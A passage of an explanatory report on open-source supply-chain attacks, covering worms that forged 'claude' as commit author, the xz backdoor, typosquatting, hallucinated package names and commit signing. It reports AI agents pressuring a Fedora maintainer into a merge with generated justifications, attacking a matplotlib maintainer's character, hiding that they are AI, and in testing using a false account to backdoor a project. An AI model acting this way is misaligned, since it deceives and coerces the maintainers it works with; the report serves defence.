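| Aguirre, for the security company Safety | August, while the list was still growing | 434 packages, 1,381 versions |
| Chainguard, summarising several trackers | August | Roughly 400 to over 2,200 packages and artifacts |

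The figures in the table come from Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Elastic, Aguirre's *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* (2026), and Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). They probably differ partly because the sources count different units. One package with three malicious versions counts as one package but three versions, and the highest figure includes "artifacts" as well as packages.

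Download figures also exaggerate the number of people at risk. Aguirre points out that npm's default version of keyv remained the old, clean one, so a plain installation would not have fetched the malicious release. The projects at risk were those that specified the new version or accepted a wide range of versions.

Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) has the best timeline of how the code entered keyv. At 09:04 UTC, five commits added settings to several of the project's branches. These settings would run the malware when a developer opened the project in VS Code or started a Claude Code session. One of the branches already had "Claude" in its name, so someone may have used the tool on keyv before. If so, new Claude settings might not have looked very strange.

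Four minutes later, a comment from Wray's account warned that automated commits had added unexpected settings and said, "Do not merge or publish until the repository and credentials are investigated." Datadog doesn't identify who wrote the comment, and the attacker was using the same account, so it isn't certain that Wray had noticed the intrusion. The attacker still put the malicious package code directly into keyv's main branch, without a recorded merge. The project's release workflow then published the package at 09:35, with a valid attestation because it came from the real build system.

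Elastic's monitoring raised an alert at 5:39 a.m. "EST". The eastern United States is on daylight time in August, so if Elastic meant local time, the alert came at 09:39 UTC, about four minutes after the malicious release was published. By 11:19, OSV had a public record of the release, *MAL-2026-11524* (2026). Elastic recommends that people who use packages wait a while before adopting new versions. In both the TanStack and keyv attacks, even a one-day delay would have given researchers time to raise the alarm first.

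The forged name is less clear here than in the earlier campaigns. Elastic lists the author name "claude" as a sign of the worm's commits. Aguirre found the name in the part of the malware that creates commits on GitHub, and concluded that the commits would appear under it with a Verified badge, because GitHub signs commits created this way. But the five signed commits in keyv's own timeline appeared under github-actions[bot], the identity GitHub uses for its automated workflows. The name may have depended on the kind of stolen credential the worm used, but none of these accounts confirms this.

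So "claude" may not have appeared on the commits that first compromised keyv. Even if it did, the attacker was using the maintainer's account and didn't need to convince a reviewer. The same is true of the projects the worm reached afterwards, where it used stolen credentials to add its commits or publish its packages.

### Has an AI label ever won a merge?

The published accounts of these three campaigns describe a pull request that caused damage without being merged, and commits that were added using stolen access. None describes a maintainer merging malicious code because an AI's name was on it. The closest example so far is Manifold Security's demonstration, which used a forged human name.

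The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring. These campaigns were discovered largely because they published packages on npm, where several security companies scan new releases within minutes. A single bad patch that a tired volunteer merged into a small project would not trigger the same alerts, and it might look like an honest mistake for years.

Such a case would also be hard to recognise afterwards. Maintainers seldom write down why they approved a patch, and they may not know how much the name influenced them. To show that a patch was merged because of its label, an investigator would need to prove that the patch was deliberately malicious, that the label was false, and that the maintainer would have reviewed the patch more carefully without the label. Investigators can often use account records to show that the label was false, as JFrog did. To show that it affected the review,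 they would probably have to rely on the maintainer's memory, or on a project rule that gave labelled patches easier review.

Attackers have so far had little reason to submit malicious code under an AI's name. A stolen credential lets them skip review and can give them access to many projects at once, whereas with patches they have to persuade one maintainer at a time. If projects protect their credentials and release systems better, attackers will have more reason to try to get patches past reviewers, and forged AI labels may become more useful to them than they were in 2026.

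### Camouflage or leftover code?

Most analysts think attackers use the false name to avoid notice. Aguirre argues this most forcefully, saying that developers have learned to skim past automated commits after two years of being surrounded by them, so the best disguise in 2026 is to look like an AI agent. On this view, the attackers exploit inattention more than trust. The attack can work even on developers who don't think Claude writes safe code, as long as they don't bother to open another commit from it.

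The best evidence for this comes from IronWorm, which put Claude's name on changes to build settings. Its code also contained a second method of attack, which replaced a project's automated workflows and would have attributed those changes to Dependabot, Renovate or GitHub's own automation. JFrog observes that each name suits the kind of change it accompanies. This match is hard to explain unless the malware's author had thought about what a developer would expect to see. However, JFrog never saw the second method in use, so the evidence shows how the author designed the disguise, but not whether it worked.

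Aguirre also points out that in August the worm skipped branches belonging to Dependabot and Copilot and added its files to others. Aguirre takes this to mean that the attacker wanted to exploit the trust people place in automation, but on branches that people actually merge. A more mundane explanation is that bots' branches tend to be short-lived, so malware placed there would soon disappear. The attacker would then have good reason to avoid them whatever name was on the commit.

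Reading intentions from malware is difficult even for people who know the code well. Aguirre worked largely from text recovered from the scrambled program, and acknowledges that listing what a program seems able to do doesn't show what it did. After an early attempt at decoding the text, Aguirre wrongly concluded that the malware had no way of surviving on an infected computer. Datadog found that the same program contained a message about exiting on Russian-language computers, but that the check behind it could never succeed. The message might be left over from an earlier version or meant to mislead investigators, and the name "claude" could be a leftover too.

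Wiz found that the August worm was heavily based on code published by TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack. The May worm already used "claude" for its commits, so whoever ran the August campaign may simply have kept the name already in the code. But the operator changed the message on the commits that planted editor settings, which suggests that someone looked at how those commits would appear and was content to leave the author name unchanged. That is weaker evidence of a deliberate disguise than choosing the name independently would be.

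IronWorm's code didn't match any malware family that JFrog knew, but it used the same commit names as the earlier worms. Its author may have copied the disguise because it seemed to work, or just because it was familiar. The use of Claude's name in all three campaigns could therefore go back to one decision by TeamPCP, so it shouldn't be counted as three independent judgements that the name was the best cover available. Nobody outside the group knows TeamPCP's reasons. The worms also contained taunts and names from the *Dune* novels, so the use of Claude's name may also have been a joke.

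Even if the attackers intended the name as camouflage, there is very little evidence about whether it worked. A fair test would compare how long similar malicious commits went unnoticed under different names, but that isn't possible with these campaigns. The five commits in keyv carried the name of a trusted GitHub bot and drew a warning within four minutes, although it isn't clear who gave it. IronWorm's commits seem to have lasted up to a few days, but some were in projects that had been dormant for years, where a commit by anyone might have gone unnoticed.

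The name's one clear effect was to help investigators after the attacks came to light. It was the same on every commit of this kind, so JFrog could find victims across GitHub with a single search, and Elastic and Snyk told developers to check their repositories for it. Such searches will work only as long as attackers reuse the same false identity.

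## What does the xz backdoor show about trust that is earned and then abused?

The attackers in the 2026 campaigns relied on stolen credentials. In the xz case, which came to light in March 2024, a maintainer willingly shared control of the project with a contributor called "Jia Tan", who had done useful work on it for more than a year. Jia Tan earned a reputation through that work, whereas a stranger who types "claude" into a commit relies on Claude's.

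xz is a set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and in 2021 he was still maintaining the project as an unpaid hobby. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, three distributions (complete operating systems built around the Linux kernel), had modified the program that handles remote logins in a way that made it load xz's code library. The attacker used this connection for a backdoor, a hidden way in, which would have let them run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

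### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch, which added a small file of text editor settings, to 29 October 2021. More patches followed, and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), an early analysis, reports no known malicious content in the first of them. Collin merged the first commit with Jia Tan's address in the author field in February 2022, more than three months after the first patch.

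That April, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, though Collin had already merged four others. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that "my resources are too limited". Kumar replied in June that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy, then gave Collin's answer as a reason for him to hand the project over. On 29 June, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

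The timeline lists seven messages from Kumar and Ens over two months. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so they were probably fakes that the attacker created to push Collin, though nobody has proved this. Collin had suggested in May, before the harshest messages, that Jia Tan might take a bigger role, so the pressure may have hastened a decision he was already considering.

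Over the next year and a half, Jia Tan gained control of one part of the project after another.

| Date | What Jia Tan had gained |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | A share of the bug reports sent to the project |
| 30 December 2022 | The ability to merge changes directly |
| 18 March 2023 | The ability to build and publish releases |
| 20 March 2023 | Reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service |
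| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

As co-maintainer, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval, The Intercept (2024) reported.

Jia Tan had an impressive record of contributions. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches across several GitHub projects. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) finds malicious code in only eight commits and concludes that such a pattern is still hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic, honest contributor. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that most of the apparently legitimate contributions are still in xz's source code.

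### Why the release differed from the source

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several test files to xz's public Git repository, and some of them contained hidden code for the backdoor. Developers need damaged and unusual files to test a compression library, and the project had long noted that many of its test files had no readable source.

The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Like many projects, xz distributed each release as an archive of the source code plus extra build files that weren't in Git. A build script found only in the archive was therefore not suspicious in itself, but Jia Tan had altered this one. When a distribution built its package from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and put it into the library.

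Anyone reading the public repository could therefore see the test files but not the script that activated them. Collin (Larhzu on GitHub) later confirmed that the script had never been in Git and that the files were harmless without it.

In early March, the backdoor in the new version began to trigger error reports from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. Jia Tan published a supposed fix that diverted attention from the cause, then replaced the test files and gave an innocent-sounding reason. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. Later that month, accounts with no other known history urged Debian to adopt it, and Debian did so on 27 March.

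Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who is not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's package, then found that the problem came from xz itself. On 29 March he published a warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), which explained that one part of the backdoor was "solely in the distributed tarballs", meaning the release archives.

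He had alerted Debian privately the day before, 33 days after the first malicious release, so the one-day delay that would have helped against the TanStack and keyv attacks would not have helped here. The distributions' own release schedules helped users more, because the bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems. Collin published clean releases on 29 May. The Wikipedia article *XZ Utils backdoor* reports that in August 2025 researchers still found the backdoor in several Debian images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, and that Debian chose to keep them as historical artefacts. Mastronardi (2026) reports in *Half a Second* that nobody has identified the person or group behind Jia Tan.

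### What each defence would have caught

Jia Tan created and signed the malicious archives, so they would have passed a signature check. That result would have been correct, because an authorised maintainer had made the release. Signatures were useful mainly afterwards, when Collin could say that he had made every archive that carried his own.

Stronger logins would not have prevented the xz backdoor either. In *Mandatory 2FA for all packagers*, msuchy proposed that Fedora require two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). One reply objected that GitHub's similar rule had not stopped xz. The objection is correct about xz, but it is a weak argument against protecting accounts from thieves.

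| Defence | What it would have shown | What it would have left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the release signature | A valid signature from a maintainer | Both parts of the backdoor |
| Two-factor login | The account's real owner logging in | Both parts of the backdoor |
| Comparing the archive with Git | An altered script among many normal extra files | The hidden code in the test files |
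| Building from Git instead of the archive | Probably nothing unusual | The hidden code, now inactive |
| Rebuilding the package from the same archive | A matching package, also with the backdoor | Both parts of the backdoor |
| Requiring a second reviewer for each commit | Test files that are very hard to read | The script, which was never in a commit |

A comparison with Git would have worked only if someone knew which differences to expect. The altered script was a modified copy of a standard file, so the most informative check would have been to compare it with the standard version. Building from Git avoids the need for these comparisons. Arch Linux began building xz from Git on the day Freund raised the alarm privately, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. Developers also created backseat-signed, a tool that helps people check a distribution's packages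 against the original source.

Independent rebuilding, in which a second party builds the software and compares the results, depends on which files the second party starts from. If two honest builders both start from the malicious archive, they can get identical packages that both contain the backdoor.

None of these measures would have taken away Jia Tan's authority. A hostile maintainer could still have put harmful code in the repository, but other people could have read all of it. Even then, they might have missed it. On 28 February, a tiny typing error in one commit switched off a security feature in xz. The commit lists Collin as its committer. The timeline suggests that he probably overlooked the error, though Jia Tan may have forged his name.

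An unrelated change to systemd might have defeated the attack. The login program loaded xz's library through systemd, and on 29 February a developer proposed that systemd stop loading the library automatically. The systemd project merged the change on 5 March, but the distributions hadn't yet adopted it when Freund found the backdoor. The proposal was part of a general effort to reduce what systemd depended on, and it didn't require anyone to judge whether Jia Tan could be trusted.

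### Earning a reputation and borrowing one

Jia Tan's first patch came almost 28 months before the first malicious release. During that time the attacker had to write useful code, answer questions, plan releases and probably keep several false identities going. The main identity became worthless once the backdoor was discovered.

A forged AI label takes seconds to write. The forger can use it on many projects in one day and try again after being caught, because the reputation at risk belongs to the company whose model they named. Because each attempt takes so little effort, the forger can tolerate a very high failure rate, which Jia Tan could not.

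But a forged label also gets the attacker much less. Jia Tan had lasting authority over the code, the releases and some of the bug reports, and could use it repeatedly without asking anyone. A label affects at most the review of the patch that carries it, and the maintainer can still reject that patch. The harmful change also has to be somewhere in what the attacker submits, whereas Jia Tan put the essential script of the xz backdoor straight into a release archive. Only someone with release rights could publish that archive as an official version, and an AI's name on a pull request does not grant those rights.

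Faking a patch's origin and abusing earned trust also call for different checks. If someone falsely attributes a patch to Claude, a project may be able to establish that it didn't come from Claude. But checking that Jia Tan's releases came from Jia Tan would have found nothing wrong. Freund considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's system, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

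The difference shrinks if an attacker gets many labelled patches merged from one account. After ten such patches, a maintainer may start to see the account as an experienced contributor and eventually offer it more rights. The attacker would still have to do acceptable work, but an AI agent can now do much of it, for many projects at once.

### Kai Gritun, February 2026

An account called "Kai Gritun" appeared on GitHub on 1 February 2026. Within days it had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories, which led to 23 commits in 22 of them, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Projects that had accepted or were considering its changes included the development tool Nx and a software kit from the internet company Cloudflare.

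The security company Socket looked into the account after it emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the database PouchDB. The sender introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, listed its merged pull requests and offered to "start small to prove quality". It didn't disclose on its GitHub profile that it was an AI, so many of the maintainers who reviewed its code may have thought they were dealing with a person.

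Socket found no malice. The merged changes had passed human review, and Socket acknowledged that they improved the projects. The account also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, so the motive was probably commercial. Socket called the account's activity "reputation farming", which means building up a visible record to seem trustworthy. The practice is older than these agents. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) described users who inflated their standing by interacting with discussions that had already ended.

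Socket's comparison with xz is useful but goes a little too far. Socket argued that an agent could now build the same reputation as Jia Tan much faster. Kai Gritun had about one commit in each project that accepted its work, and no project is reported to have given it the right to merge or publish anything. Jia Tan became important to one overworked maintainer through sustained help, much of it in private. A long list of small successes might get the next patch a friendlier review, but a maintainer would need far more trust in a contributor to grant release rights.

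### The agent in Fedora, April and May 2026

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on testing for Fedora, wrote publicly to a contributor whose account seemed to be running an unsupervised AI agent. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) dates the first suspicious activity to 7 April. The agent had assigned itself dozens of bug reports, closed others and posted explanations that sounded plausible but often didn't help.

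It also sent patches to other projects through related accounts. AI Beat (2026) lists five: a tool for granting administrator privileges, an image viewer, an audio program, Fedora's installer Anaconda and a tool for submitting packages to the openSUSE distribution. Some of these projects accepted its patches.

The Anaconda patch was presented as a fix for a bug that made installation fail, but it preserved a startup option that seemed unrelated to the bug. When reviewers objected, the agent replied with a series of generated justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Borisov reports in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* that Anaconda 45.5 included two related pull requests. AI Beat dates that release to 26 May and the version that removed the change to 2 June.

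Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious, and LinuxSecurity's *Fedora AI Contributor Incident Highlights New Open Source Risks* reports no evidence of malware or a backdoor. But AI Beat interprets the choice of projects as preparation for a later attack, because an installer, a privilege tool and a packaging tool would all be valuable to an intruder. That seems too confident, since the projects also included an image viewer and an audio program, which are much less obvious targets, and an agent working through whatever bugs it found could have produced the same list.

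It is unclear who was running the agent. The contributor said someone had stolen his credentials. But Williamson noticed that the GitHub account the contributor now gave as his own was an hour old, and that his recent emails didn't read like his earlier ones. The contributor also proposed a code word to mark anything he had personally checked, but he announced it on a public mailing list, so anyone could have copied it.

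The account's activity in Fedora's bug tracker went back to at least 2016, and its group memberships let it reassign and close bugs. In the tracker, the agent therefore benefited from standing that a person had earned. This probably mattered less in Anaconda, where the patch came from a separate GitHub account. Martin Kolman, who works on the installer, said the team at first saw an eager new contributor whose replies were slightly strange but plausible. The agent seems to have got the patch merged mainly by continuing to reply, and nothing suggests that a model's name helped.

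Kolman warned that the preparation for an attack like xz could look very similar. Seven messages may have been enough to hurry Collin, and an agent can write that many in a few minutes. Maintainers were already under strain before the Fedora incident. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described volunteers flooded with AI-written security reports that lacked detail. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts how, in February, an agent attacked the character of a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib in a published post after he closed its pull request. In a later test, an agent used a false second account when people challenged its change to a real project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

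Fedora already had a policy that makes human contributors fully accountable for their AI-assisted contributions. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* points out that this policy could not work if the account was stolen. Fedora's engineering steering committee (FESCo) has since voted to require two-factor authentication for the project's most privileged packagers, giving existing ones three months to comply (FESCo, *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*). This should make such accounts harder to steal. It wouldn't have helped the Anaconda reviewer, who needed either a rule that an unanswered technical objection blocks a merge or a colleague with time to take over the argument.

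Other projects are restricting who can contribute. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that this reduces the volume of poor submissions but does not solve the problem of trust, because the malicious xz releases came from an account the project already trusted. Limiting pull requests to existing collaborators would probably have kept the agent's patch out of Anaconda, along with patches from honest newcomers. It would not have stopped Jia Tan in 2023, who was by then merging other people's patches.

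## What does typosquatting teach about names that look trustworthy?

Jia Tan worked for more than two years to earn the trust that the xz attack needed. A typosquatter skips that work by registering a name that people mistake for one they already trust. Package registries fought this trick long before AI models wrote much code, so their experience is a good guide to how much name checks can help against a forged AI label.

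### How a lookalike package gets installed

When a developer types a package's name into an installer, the installer downloads whatever the registry holds under exactly that name. Names on npm and PyPI generally go to the first person to claim them, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). If the developer gets one letter wrong and a stranger has registered that spelling, the installer downloads the stranger's code. That code may run during installation, with the developer's access to the computer.

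The developer thinks the name looks right and the installer only compares characters, so neither checks who owns it. Often nobody reads the name at all, because another package requested it. In *Defending Against Package Typosquatting*, Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues describe a popular web development tool that lists 33 packages but ends up requiring 391. A misspelled dependency in any of them could affect everyone who installs the tool.

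These mistakes can last a long time. Taylor and colleagues found a copy of lodash, a very popular JavaScript library, under a name with two letters swapped. The copy contained no malware, but it was an old version with a known vulnerability. They emailed the maintainers of packages that depended on it, and all three who replied said they had meant to use lodash. Many of the affected packages had been using the copy for over a year.

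Taylor and colleagues counted 1,002 typosquatting incidents in three years of security advisories from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Attackers mostly imitate well-known names. LWN reported that in a study of PyPI by the technology investor IQT, 28% of the typosquatting attacks imitated one of the 50 most popular packages and 63% one of the top 500. Attackers can also automate the work. Veracode counted 566 lookalike packages from a single campaign in March 2024, including 38 variations on one plotting library's name.

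Recent totals are larger but cover all kinds of malware. The security company ReversingLabs found more than 10,000 malicious open-source packages in 2025, 90% of them on npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). On PyPI the number fell from 1,575 to 891. These figures include genuine packages that attackers had taken over, so they don't show whether typosquatting is growing.

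It is even harder to find out how often a lookalike fools someone. Researchers usually have only download counts, which include downloads by security scanners and mirror sites as well as by people.

### Four kinds of confusion

| What the attacker registers | What the victim relies on |
|---|---|
| A misspelt version of a package's name | The spelling looking right |
| A package name that includes a company's name | The company having published it |
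| An account that resembles an official one | The account belonging to the company |
| A package name that an AI model invented | The model having recommended a real package |

Misspelled names are the easiest to detect. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. All 18 misspelling attacks in IQT's study were within two changes of the real name. But IQT also counted 14 attacks that used a plausible variation with no typo, such as a different abbreviation of the same words. IQT considered these difficult to defend against because they depend on how people associate words.

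On 29 January 2025, someone uploaded two malicious packages to the Python Package Index (PyPI), one misspelling the name of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as "deepseeek" and the other adding to it, as "deepseekai". Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* reports that the uploader's account was created in June 2023, so a rule against new accounts would not have stopped them. SecurityWeek's *Developers Targeted With Malware Disguised as DeepSeek Package* reports that Positive Technologies detected the packages within minutes and PyPI removed them within an hour, but they were still downloaded more than 200 times. Anyone who copied the package name from DeepSeek's own documentation would have avoided both.

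A lookalike account can do more damage because it can offer a product under its exact name. In May 2026, an account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, posted a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main difference was an instruction to run a file that installed a password stealer on Windows computers.

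The fake became the site's top trending repository, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer found the malware and reported it, and Hugging Face removed the repository. Users could have avoided it by checking whether the account belonged to OpenAI, but the popularity figures would have misled them.

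### Names that an AI invents

When a language model writes code, it sometimes refers to a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register that name and wait for the model to recommend it to someone. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

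*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models make up package names. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples for Python and JavaScript tasks, which were taken from Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from any installation commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

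Of 2.23 million package references, 440,445 (19.7%) were to packages that didn't exist, with 205,474 different names among them. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, made this error much less often than the open ones.

Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, then checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Model or group | Tested by | Share of package references that were invented |
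|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 16 | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.59% |
| Average of the commercial models | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek 1B, the best open model | Spracklen and colleagues | 13.63% |
| Average of the open models | Spracklen and colleagues | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 4.77% |
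| DeepSeek V3.2 | Churilov | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 5.02% |

The leading open model has caught up with the commercial ones, but the best rate has hardly changed. The comparison is slightly inexact because Churilov counted packages named in the code and in installation commands rather than asking the models for a list. Churilov also didn't test agents that can look up a package before recommending it, and companies have released stronger models since.

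An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if the model repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Most names were specific to one model, but Churilov found 104 that all five of the newer models invented. A malicious package with one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

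Checking for misspellings would miss most invented package names. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues examined were within two character changes of a real package's name. Nearly half were six or more changes away.

The researcher Bar Lanyado ran the best-known test of whether people install such packages. In January 2024 he published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing for a Hugging Face tool, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Automated systems may have made many of those downloads, but some probably came from people following a model's advice.

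Attackers don't yet seem to be registering these names in large numbers. Of 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked for about six months, someone registered 25, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The list of shared names had become public by accident in April, giving attackers easy targets. Churilov found no sign that this led to more registrations, but the study was too small to detect anything but a large increase.

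Models can also invent a package's origin. In one test from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked a model how to use an npm package that didn't exist. The model described it as a Microsoft library and gave a command to install it. Of the 17 models in the study, this one made things up least often. A developer might not check a package that Microsoft supposedly made, even though the only evidence of its origin is the model's answer.

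### What the registries catch

PyPI automatically checks new project names for similarity to existing ones and flags possible typosquatting (PyPI, 2025). The check has gaps. In the forum discussion *Typo squatting on PyPI*, one user said PyPI had rejected a name they considered acceptable, then let them start registering one that differed from a real project's name only by two swapped letters.

A stricter check would produce many more false alarms. Short names are especially hard to check because many legitimate ones differ by only a letter or two. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) concluded that comparing short names in pairs to find typosquatting was "bound to be fruitless".

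*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025), a study of a detector that Socket uses, has the best figures on false alarms. The researchers examined 601 packages that an earlier detector had flagged for their names but that scanners had not identified as malware, and judged 77% of them harmless. Their own detector also checks a package's description, maintainers and history. In testing, it cleared 391 of 463 harmless packages and still caught 87% of known attacks.

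The results were less clear in real use. Over three months, Socket's analysts went through 1,561 alerts and confirmed 301 as threats. The other 1,260 count as false alarms, but the researchers say many were suspicious packages with no malware yet, which analysts had left unreviewed. The analysts had not yet reached another 37,266 alerts. False alarms also upset honest publishers, and one of Socket's customers complained that a warning had harmed its reputation.

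Warning developers at installation requires fewer resources. The tool built by Taylor and colleagues warns someone who is about to install a little-used package whose name resembles that of a popular one. It detected 88.1% of known cases in the main test and 99.4% on RubyGems, and gave a warning on at most 0.5% of installations. Someone who installs ten packages a day would see a warning at most about once every 20 days, which seems tolerable. But the tool's rules are based on past attacks, so it would probably do worse against new kinds, and it wouldn't detect most AI-invented names.

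With reserved namespaces, a registry doesn't have to judge whether names are too similar. On npm, a company can own a scope, which is a prefix to the package name, and nobody else can publish under it. Churilov sent an early list of shared invented names to PyPI's security team and to Socket. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Four of the other six were in a scope that an organisation already owned. PyPI, which has no scopes, reported that its list of banned names and its spelling rules left 41 of more than 100 names available. A scope protects only its exact name, though. Jiang and colleagues found an attacker using a scope that closely resembled that of a popular JavaScript tool.

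PyPI also offers organisation accounts, which help users see who is responsible for a package. By the end of 2025, 7,742 of these accounts managed 9,059 projects, compared with more than 130,000 new projects that year. The accounts help only if users check them, and a genuine publisher can still lose control of a package. In November 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package in its real PyPI project, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026).

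PyPI removes malware quickly once someone reports it. In 2025 it handled 66% of reports within four hours and 92% within a day, with one full-time safety engineer and a few volunteers, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. But it usually leaves a harmless package alone even if its name looks suspicious. In the forum discussion, a PyPI administrator explained that names are limited and nobody can predict what a package will become. A copied description, the administrator said, is clear evidence of impersonation. This policy is a reasonable use of limited staff time, but it lets attackers publish a harmless package and add malware later. In 32 of 240 npm attacks that Jiang and colleagues examined, attackers added the malware five or more days after publishing the package.

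### From package names to AI labels

These defences work, to the extent they do, because every package name has one owner. The registry can refuse a name, reserve it or take it away. An attacker imitating a package has to choose a slightly different name, and a similarity check looks for that difference.

Anyone can write "Claude" in the author field of a Git commit, spelled correctly, as the attackers did in the 2026 campaigns. A check for similar names can't catch this, because the forged name is identical to the real one. It would be more likely to flag an honest contributor with a similar name. Anthropic can't reserve the name either, because Git has no registry of authors. In *Who's Pushing the Code?*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for impersonation in 12.5 million GitHub commits and found it hard to detect, because GitHub treats it the same way as ordinary collaboration.

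Name checks are more useful for the account that opens a pull request. Account names on GitHub are unique, so an attacker who doesn't control an AI company's official account has to use a different name. A registry such as PyPI has to compare each new name with hundreds of thousands of others, but a project that accepts patches from three AI agents can list their three official accounts and require an exact match. This would catch every lookalike account with almost no false alarms, as long as the project gets the account names from the companies.

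## What does a signed commit prove?

Checking which account opened a pull request doesn't verify who wrote the commits inside it, because commits can carry any name. The usual advice is to sign commits. A valid signature proves less than GitHub's green "Verified" badge suggests, and what it proves depends on whose key made it.

### How signing works

A commit has an author field for the person who wrote the change and a committer field for the person who recorded it in Git. These are usually the same person, but Linux kernel contributors, for example, email their patches to a maintainer, who commits them. A third person, named in neither field, may upload the commit to GitHub.

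If Dana signs her fix for the date library, this happens:

1. Git gathers the commit's contents: the state of the files, the hash of the previous commit, the author and committer, the dates and the message.
2. A program on Dana's computer hashes these contents and uses her private key to compute a signature from the hash.
3. Git stores the signature in the commit, and Dana uploads it.
4. GitHub takes the public key that Dana added to her account and checks the signature against the contents.
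5. GitHub checks that the committer's email address belongs to Dana's account and that she has confirmed it.

The badge ties the commit to Dana's GitHub account, because someone logged in to that account and added the signing key. GitHub hasn't verified who Dana is, so the badge ties the commit to a person only as far as the account does. A company can instead issue its staff certificates that trace back to an authority GitHub trusts, but hardly any open-source developers use them.

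A Git commit has room for only one signature, the committer's, so Dana's signature would pass even if she listed Claude as the author. GitHub's vigilant mode partly addresses this. If the named author has turned it on, GitHub marks a commit signed by someone else only as "Partially verified" because, in its words, the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author".

### Signatures that GitHub adds

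When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub creates the commit and signs it with its own key. The commit gets the same Verified badge as Dana's, but the evidence behind it is a login rather than a private key that only one person should hold.

Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues presented the largest study of commit signing, *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, at the security conference NDSS in February 2025. GitHub had made 2,961,704 of the 4,063,376 signatures in their sample, and developers had made nearly all the rest. Among signatures that passed the check, about 77% were GitHub's own, so a maintainer who sees the badge and doesn't open the details should probably assume that GitHub signed the commit. The study recommended that GitHub display its own signatures differently from those made by developers.

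GitHub also signs for bots by default. Hutchings, who announced this for the company, described signing as a way for a user or bot to vouch for a commit's integrity "and that they authored it". The claim about authorship is too strong, because the author field can name someone other than the signer.

### How many developers sign

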